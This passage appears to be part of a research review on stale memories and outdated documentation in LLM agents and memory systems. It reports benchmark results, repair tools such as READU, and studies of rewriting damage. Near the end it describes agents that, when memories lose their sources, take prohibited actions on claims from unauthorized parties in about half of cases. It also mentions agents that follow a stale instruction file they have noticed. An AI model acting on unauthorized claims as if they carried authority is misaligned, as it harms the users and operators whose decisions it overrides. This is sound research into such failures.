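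Labeling each statement with its year takes much less work than overwriting old ones. The last column of the table shows that with these labels, Qwen chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time, even from contaminated results. Explicit validity limits had a similar effect on large models in the tests with outdated documents. An agent can therefore keep its old memories safely if the prompt shows their dates and the dates are right.

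### Recognizing that two statements concern the same fact

Before a system can overwrite an old memory, it has to recognize that a new statement replaces it, which Murshed calls same-fact detection. Yadav's system, MemStrata, does this by splitting each statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, MemStrata marks the stored one as expired. On four small tests of changing software facts, MemStrata answered 95 to 100 percent of questions correctly, compared with 20 to 47 percent for ordinary retrieval.

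Those tests used sentences that were identical except for the changed value. People rarely write that consistently. After introducing Marcelo Ebrard, a Mexican politician, they might call him "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". Murshed tested the effect of using such short forms in later statements wherever one exists. The table gives the share of questions for which the top result was current.

| How the system matches statements | Full names | Short names |
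|---|---|---|
| Similarity above a cut-off | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact match with a list of full names | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Approximate spelling match | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of known short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| Approximate spelling match, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| List of known short forms, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |

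Exact matching fails because the string "Marcelo Ebrard" does not appear in a sentence that contains only the surname "Ebrard". The system therefore stores the new statement as a separate fact and keeps the old one. A question that uses the full name then matches the old statement better than the new one.

Even perfect name matching loses 15 points. It keeps the right statement, but that statement now uses the name "Ebrard", so a similarity search for "Marcelo Ebrard" sometimes misses it. Applying the same matching to the question recovers much of this loss without extra data.

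These results are optimistic because the approximate matcher's list of names contained exactly the people and organizations in the questions. Expanding the list from 468 names to 2,995 widened the gap between approximate and perfect matching from 11 to 29 points. Comparing spellings also doesn't help with real nicknames, such as VR46 for the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi.

Murshed also used GLM-4.6 for the matching, giving it the four most similar stored statements for each new one. It reached 84.6 percent with full names and 45.9 percent with short ones. The right statement was usually among the four, but GLM often didn't match it to the new one. GLM had no list of names, so the comparison with the other methods isn't quite fair. A model with such a list might do much better.

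Overwriting has a further weakness, which is that it trusts the order in which statements arrive. Suppose that for a share *p* of facts, an old report arrives after the new one. Each late report replaces a correct memory with a stale one. Exact matching with full names should then put the current version first for about

$$0.972 \times (1 - p)$$

of the questions. Murshed's results follow this closely, with 87.5 percent at *p* = 0.1 and 48.6 percent at *p* = 0.5. Contamination stays at zero throughout, since the reader now sees only the stale version and has nothing to compare it with. A system can avoid this by overwriting only when the new statement has a later date, but it then depends on the dates. When Murshed shuffled the dates, the date-checked version of overwriting fell to 48.8 percent. Someone therefore has to make sure that either the dates or the order of arrival can be trusted.

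### How deployed memory systems handled replacements

Murshed then ran three installable memory systems, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, along with his own reconstruction of ERASE, a published method. All four received the same statements about 150 facts. Qwen2.5-14B used the top five memories to answer questions, without seeing any dates.

| System | Contamination | Correct, full names | Correct, short names |
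|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector search | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0, older release | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0, newer release | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, as installed | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem, run by Qwen | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| LangMem, run by GLM | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE, run by Qwen | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
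| ERASE, run by GLM | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |

In the older release of Mem0, a language model compared each new statement with similar stored memories and could update or delete them. The newer release only adds memories. Mem0 confirms this in its guide to the new algorithm, which keeps both facts when, for example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco. Mem0 says it made the change because overwriting sometimes erased important information. The company has also announced a feature that it describes as setting an end date on an old state when a new one takes over. Neither release that Murshed tested returned such a date, so a model reading their output could not use end dates to choose between old and new facts.

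Graphiti had the opposite problem. It marked old facts as invalid for 157 of the 179 changes in the full-name test, but its default search still returned them. A developer who checked only whether Graphiti detects replacements would miss this problem. Putting the valid facts first raised accuracy from 59.3 to 89.3 percent without any new information.

LangMem and ERASE edit the stored text, and their results depended heavily on which model did the editing. GLM turned LangMem's separate facts into career summaries that named several teams, and Qwen then often failed to pick out the current team. With ERASE, Qwen deleted facts about people whom the new statement did not mention, and for 13 percent of the facts, no version remained in the results. GLM made this mistake far less often and produced the best score in the table.

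The test shows that a system can store a correction and still fail to deliver it, as Graphiti did. But it used only 150 facts and one model to answer the questions, so it can't establish which product is best, particularly since two releases of Mem0 behave so differently.

OpenAI faces the same problem with ChatGPT's memory, which it launched in April 2024 and rebuilt in 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* quotes the company on its earlier efforts to "offset the staleness of saved memories". *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's own test of updating outdated information, on which the success rate rose from 9.4 percent in 2024 to 75.1 percent.

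### Changes that the user never states

In StaleBench, both statements concern the same attribute of the same person. Real users often reveal changes less directly. A user who once said he cycles to work every day might ask months later how to recover from a broken leg. He doesn't mention cycling this time, but an assistant that plans his commute should now leave out the bicycle.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind. Half involve two remarks about the same attribute, such as living in Seattle and later setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as the broken leg does. Chao and colleagues hid the two remarks in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) and tested each scenario with three questions:

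- **Recognition:** does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **False premise:** since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Application:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table averages the results for the two kinds of scenario.

| System | Recognition | False premise | Application | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
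| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, was the best of the ordinary models. It usually recognized that a memory was outdated when asked directly, but it applied the change less often and usually accepted questions that assumed the old situation still held. Newer models may well do better.

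GPT-5.4's low score is surprising, because it correctly answered 92 percent of Patel's questions about changed facts when given the relevant conversations, and 77 percent when working from its own short notes. The changes in STALE are less direct, but its conversations are also far longer, so we can't tell from the two scores which difference matters more.

The false-premise scores probably exaggerate the problem. Chao and colleagues would count a bicycle maintenance plan as a failure if it didn't mention the owner's injured leg, but the plan could still be useful because the bicycle needs maintenance while the leg heals. Some of the required inferences are also doubtful. In one scenario, the user says he has got used to life in Portland and later finds a desert scorpion in his boot. The model is supposed to conclude that he no longer lives in Portland, but he might be on a trip.

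Other tests also found a gap between recognition and action, which makes the finding easier to trust. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a tool-using agent retrieved the latest value of a fact in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and found that they recognized conflicts between memories more reliably than they asked the user to clarify them. The agents that noticed a stale instruction file but followed it anyway showed a similar gap.

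### Resolving the conflict when the new fact arrives

When new evidence arrived, LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the STALE test, found the old evidence among its three closest memories in 60.5 percent of cases, but it flagged only 3.3 percent of those old memories for an update. The rest stayed in the store alongside the new evidence. Even when LightMem later retrieved the new evidence, GPT-4o-mini failed 99 percent of the false-premise questions.

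Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to settle such conflicts at the moment of writing. In the cycling example, it would work roughly like this:

1. The system reads the new conversation and extracts a possible change: the user has broken his leg.
2. It collects the old memories that the change could affect, including ones from other parts of the user's life, such as his commute.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current situation is unknown.
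4. When the user asks for a commute plan, the system bases its answer on the memories that are still active and treats the stale ones as history.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, above that of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the gain came from recognition and false premises. On application, CUPMem reached only 37.5 percent, well below Gemini's 63.0, so a correct store did not guarantee that a weak model would use it well. The same team designed both STALE and CUPMem. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes CUPMem as a prototype for the STALE setting, not a general memory system, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

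The second step is the hardest, because the system has to infer which memories depend on the changed fact. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store those dependencies explicitly. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system retires the old address and follows its links to the restaurant suggestions and commuting assumptions that relied on it. It keeps the old address as history, since the user may later ask where they used to live.

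Wang and colleagues point out that this revives an idea from the expert-system era. The truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion if a reason failed. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was hard to maintain because it lacked such a record. Likewise, a memory that recommends a restaurant will remain after the user moves unless the store links the recommendation to Sydney.

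The evidence that following the links helps is still weak. On 300 questions, switching this step off raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The links also came from human annotators. A deployed agent would have to work them out from its own notes, which may be harder.

### Stale notes that look new

In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), Hu and Ramachandran tested how a model's size affects its reliance on a stale memory. They used four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

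Half of the 300 scenarios could be solved only from memory, as when a user asks the agent to book "my usual airline" and the stored airline is out of date. In the other half, the prompt also contained current information from an authoritative source. For example, the calendar might list a meeting in Room B when the stored note has it in Room A. The table shows how often each model acted on the stale value, where 1.00 means every time.

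| Model size | Nothing newer available | Plain stale note beside current information | Stale note dated newer, strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 billion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first column of results fits the claim that a system uses stale knowledge without detecting that it is out of date, but no model could have done much better. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the airline had changed, and the models had to choose one of three options. It would have been sensible to ask the user, but the test did not allow it. An agent with a single stale memory is in the same position as one with a single stale page about a shop's return period.

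When current information was also in view, the three larger models never followed a plain stale note. Dating the note later than the calendar entry reversed this, and the largest model then followed the note every time. In a separate experiment that varied the date independently of other features, a later date raised reliance on the stale note by 0.56 for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.26 for the smallest model, and a gap of one day was enough to produce the effect. The larger models were also better at reading the dates, which probably explains why false dates misled them more. Making the note's source sound official had a much smaller effect, between 0.11 and 0.14 at every model size.

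Hu and Ramachandran also compared two remedies. Labelling each item with its source and date raised the largest model's accuracy from 41 to 95 percent, but the smallest model's only from 49 to 79 percent. Removing the stale item before the model saw it brought all four models to at least 95 percent. Small models therefore seem to need stale items removed beforehand, while larger ones can manage with accurate labels. This pattern may not hold for today's strongest models, which are far larger than any in the study.

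It is also somewhat unfair to call the larger models gullible, because a note written after the calendar entry may well record a late change of room, and following it would be right. The error was in the note's date. An agent could create the same error by copying an old fact into a new summary and stamping it with today's date. A model that reads dates well would then have good reason to believe the old fact.

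## Whether language models can maintain the knowledge they rely on

Each new XCON maintainer needed about a year of training, and Mary Kay lost a useful program because nobody at the company could edit its 40 rules. A language model could probably have written the new rules Mary Kay's team needed, and it can rewrite a page in seconds for anyone who asks, so the main obstacle to upkeep may have disappeared.

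The usual reply is that writing an update was always easier than learning that the world has changed and finding someone with the authority to say what is now true. The Boston hospital's amiodarone alert fits this view, since its owners could have corrected the drug code quickly if they had known about the change.

Neither view explains the youtube-dl case that Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* In February 2023, a change at YouTube broke youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. The developers fixed the code the next day but published no new release, so the update command in the README still led to a version from 2021. The maintainers knew this, had the authority to edit the README, and were already posting working instructions in a discussion thread. Nobody corrected the README, though it would have taken minutes, and over the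 next three and a half months, 518 of the 670 problem reports they received were about the failure they had already fixed. A program that pointed out the mismatch might have helped more than one that could write the correction.

### Repairing text that the code contradicts

Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, describe such a program. It examines each commit as follows:

1. A language model reads the change and discards it if it is unlikely to have made any documentation wrong.
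2. One agent searches the project for documentation that the new code contradicts. Another checks claims about outside things, such as web addresses and software packages.
3. The model reviews the resulting alerts and drops weak or duplicate ones.
4. An agent writes a correction for each alert that remains.

One of the agent's repairs was to the Linux documentation. A commit had renamed a field in the code for device drivers from mmap to mmap_prepare, but a guide for driver developers still gave the old name. The agent saw the change in the commit, searched the documentation for related terms, and found the outdated line. It corrected the field's name but kept a nearby mention of mmap(), which correctly referred to the memory-mapping operation. A search-and-replace would have made that mention wrong. The maintainers could check the correction by comparing two files, and they accepted it.

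Baek and colleagues ran READU on 6,000 commits from six large projects. It raised 325 alerts, of which 244 (75 percent) identified genuine errors that the commit had introduced, and it repaired 217 of those correctly. Another 32 alerts described plausible errors that were older than the commit. At the reported prices, each correct repair cost about 20 cents, compared with roughly $870 for each rule that Digital changed in 1987. Drafting a correction is no longer a significant expense, even though the Digital figure covers much more work, including testing, and the 20 cents leaves out the time of the people who review the repairs.

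The number of missed errors is harder to establish, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in those projects. But two general-purpose coding tools, run on the same commits, found 34 and 44 genuine errors that no other tool in the comparison found. READU's share of the known errors is therefore at most

$$\frac{244}{244+34+44} \approx 0.76$$

Errors that every tool missed would lower this figure further, although 23 of the 78 errors READU missed were only typing or formatting mistakes. All the tools ran on a cheap open model, so a stronger model might find more errors.

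The researchers also reported 66 errors to the projects, including some from an earlier run.

| Project | Genuine errors in the test | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 120 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGPT | 75 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Linux | 26 | 22 | 22 | 4 |
| Spring Boot | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| TensorFlow | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| React | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Maintainers confirmed all 44 reports in the three projects that responded. The other three had not responded, and two of them accounted for four-fifths of the errors in the test. Six projects are too few to show that inattentive maintainers cause errors, but a correct repair doesn't help until someone accepts it.

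Agents also don't always do upkeep that would be easy for them. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that once an agent changes a file without documenting the change, that file is far less likely to get documentation later. The agents could have written the documentation with almost no effort. Somebody probably has to make upkeep part of the task, as with the coding agents that never corrected a stale instruction file while fixing bugs.

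### Why rare updates produce many false alarms

Gao and colleagues tried to predict which code changes call for a README update. They tested 25,511 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review, from 714 projects. Their best version caught half of the pull requests in which developers had updated the README, and wrongly flagged only 1.3 percent of the others. Yet only 28 percent of its flags would match a real update, because only about 1 percent of pull requests include one. If *p* is that share, *r* the share of updates caught and *f* the rate of false flags, the share of flags that are right is

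$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.50}{0.01 \times 0.50 + 0.99 \times 0.013} \approx 0.28$$

Halving the rate of false flags would raise the result to about 44 percent.

The true share is probably higher than 28 percent, because developers sometimes forget an update that the program correctly flags. The researchers examined 163 flags on pull requests that had not changed the README, but where someone edited the flagged section within a month. They judged that 35 of the flags identified oversights, and in 10 of those cases the README was still wrong. The models were also much weaker than today's best.

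Even a better model would still miss some README updates. In one pull request, a developer improved the program's logging and also added a new group chat to the README. A model could not have learned from the code that the chat existed.

### A licence question that the code could not settle

A maintainer of JabRef, an open-source reference manager, reviewed eight of the recommendations made by Gao and colleagues' program and accepted six. One of the rejected recommendations was to update the README's licence section for a new feature with a legal constraint.

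The maintainer called this "a good tip" but left the section alone. The constraint came from outside libraries and did not change JabRef's general licence, so the team had to decide whether to accept the legal risk. Anyone could settle the Linux question by looking up the field's current name, but no file in JabRef could show how much legal risk its team would accept. The program was useful for raising the question, since a language model could have written a fluent licence section for either decision.

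A program can only partly check many cases. It can detect that code breaks a written rule, but it can't determine whether the team should change the code or the rule. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which architects often resolved such conflicts by changing their model of the system rather than the code. READU's repair instructions also favour editing the documentation. That is the right repair when a field has been renamed, but under the same policy READU might delete a ban on the MUI library while the team was still removing MUI from its code.

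### What repeated rewriting loses

Even a model that knows what to change may damage the rest of the document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with pairs of edits that would restore the original content if done perfectly. In one pair, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense type, then merges them in date order.

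After ten such pairs of edits (20 edits in total), documents edited by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 percent for similarity to the original, compared with 73.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Most of the loss came from occasional large failures, and 62 percent of Gemini's runs had none, so a reviewer who checked a few edits could easily conclude that the model was reliable.

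These tasks reorganize whole documents, whereas most upkeep changes a few lines. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and reports an average loss of under 1 percent for Python code. GPT-5.4 also did better on shorter documents, scoring 91.4 percent on those of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent on those of about 10,000. A short instruction file should therefore be safer to edit than a long manual. Scores had risen from 14.7 percent for GPT-4o to 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4 within 16 months, and stronger models have come out since the test.

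An agent that condenses its experience into general lessons and keeps revising them faces a harder task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it had solved without any memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so neither the solutions nor the use of memory can explain the loss.

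Unlike in the earlier cases, where the world changed, here the text itself changed and matched the same puzzles less well. Some lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, and others combined advice from unrelated tasks. Compton and Jansen had seen the first problem in expert systems.

The researchers also restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory, to find out which steps caused the harm.

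| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Could add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Could only add lessons | 50.0% |
| Could add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Could only add, without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. But banning rewriting while still allowing deletion gained 20.8 points, and hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones gained 20.0, so rewriting lessons and showing the model earlier ones look about equally harmful. Deletion helped, which fits Murshed's finding that replacing an outdated fact gives better answers than keeping both versions. Removing a whole entry is apparently safer for an agent than repeatedly rewording one.

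More capable agents had similar trouble when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 with it and ended at 68 after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40 percent without memory, peaked at 58 and ended at 48, so its memory still helped somewhat. Measuring from the highest score exaggerates these declines because any peak is partly luck.

One remedy is to keep the original records and treat any summary as temporary. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) tests an agent that writes lessons only for the task at hand and never stores them. The agent solved more new tasks and cost less in model calls. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes periodically checking memories against a log that the agent cannot alter, because repeated rewriting can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*,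 supports keeping such a log because without one, a later rewrite cannot restore what an earlier rewrite removed.

Keeping every record brings back the problem of old and new facts stored side by side, so the agent needs to see each record's date.

### Whether a memory keeps track of who said something

The date is not enough if the agent can't tell whether the manager or a customer made the statement. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested whether memory systems preserve this distinction. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact or decision directly. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that cannot authorize the later action, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then condensed the conversations using seven sets of memory-writing instructions,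 most adapted from existing products.

The models left out 74.0 percent of the unauthorized claims, stored 8.2 percent with their limits intact, and stored 17.8 percent with more authority than their sources allowed. About two-thirds of the stored unauthorized claims had therefore gained authority. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and the remaining one stored none of the unauthorized claims. The models also lost 38.5 percent of the claims that users had stated directly.

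When a memory no longer showed its source, agents later took the prohibited action in 50.3 percent of unauthorized cases and the correct action in 49.4 percent of authorized ones, so they treated the two almost identically. Correctly labeling each memory with what it could authorize cut the rate of prohibited actions to 5.8 percent.

A model can also assign those labels. In a test of the whole process, automatic labels reduced prohibited actions from 59 of 350 to none, and the agent completed 140 legitimate tasks with labels and 139 without them. The test used a simple policy in which only the user could authorize an action. A company would need more detailed rules, because a manager may have authority over returns but not over product safety.

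### Who should approve a change

For facts that the code can confirm, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues recommend putting changes to instruction files through the usual code review. A second automated check can reduce the reviewers' work. READU's step for dropping weak alerts cut false alarms from 180 to 81, but it also dropped 31 genuine errors. A team could reasonably let software update the path to a renamed folder by itself if a test confirms the new path and the change is easy to undo.

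Code review gives much less protection for policies and unwritten practices. An engineer can see that a new returns page is clear and matches the website, but may not know whether the manager approved 14 days. The manager, or someone the manager has authorized, has to approve the change. The page should record who decided and when, in a label that agents cannot rewrite when they later summarize the page. Otherwise an agent might condense a customer's mistaken remark into a statement that looks like official policy.

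Approval may not take long. The JabRef maintainer said he or she took about 20 seconds to assess one unnecessary recommendation. Across the full histories of 20 projects, the program flagged 1,832 pull requests that had left the README unchanged. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them all would take about ten hours, assuming the reviewer already knows the project. Harder cases would take longer. Krentsel and colleagues worry that agents will write lessons faster than people can check them, but the workload looks manageable for README files at least. It may be harder to find someone who knows the answer and will respond, as the unanswered reports to Ollama, AutoGPT and React suggest.
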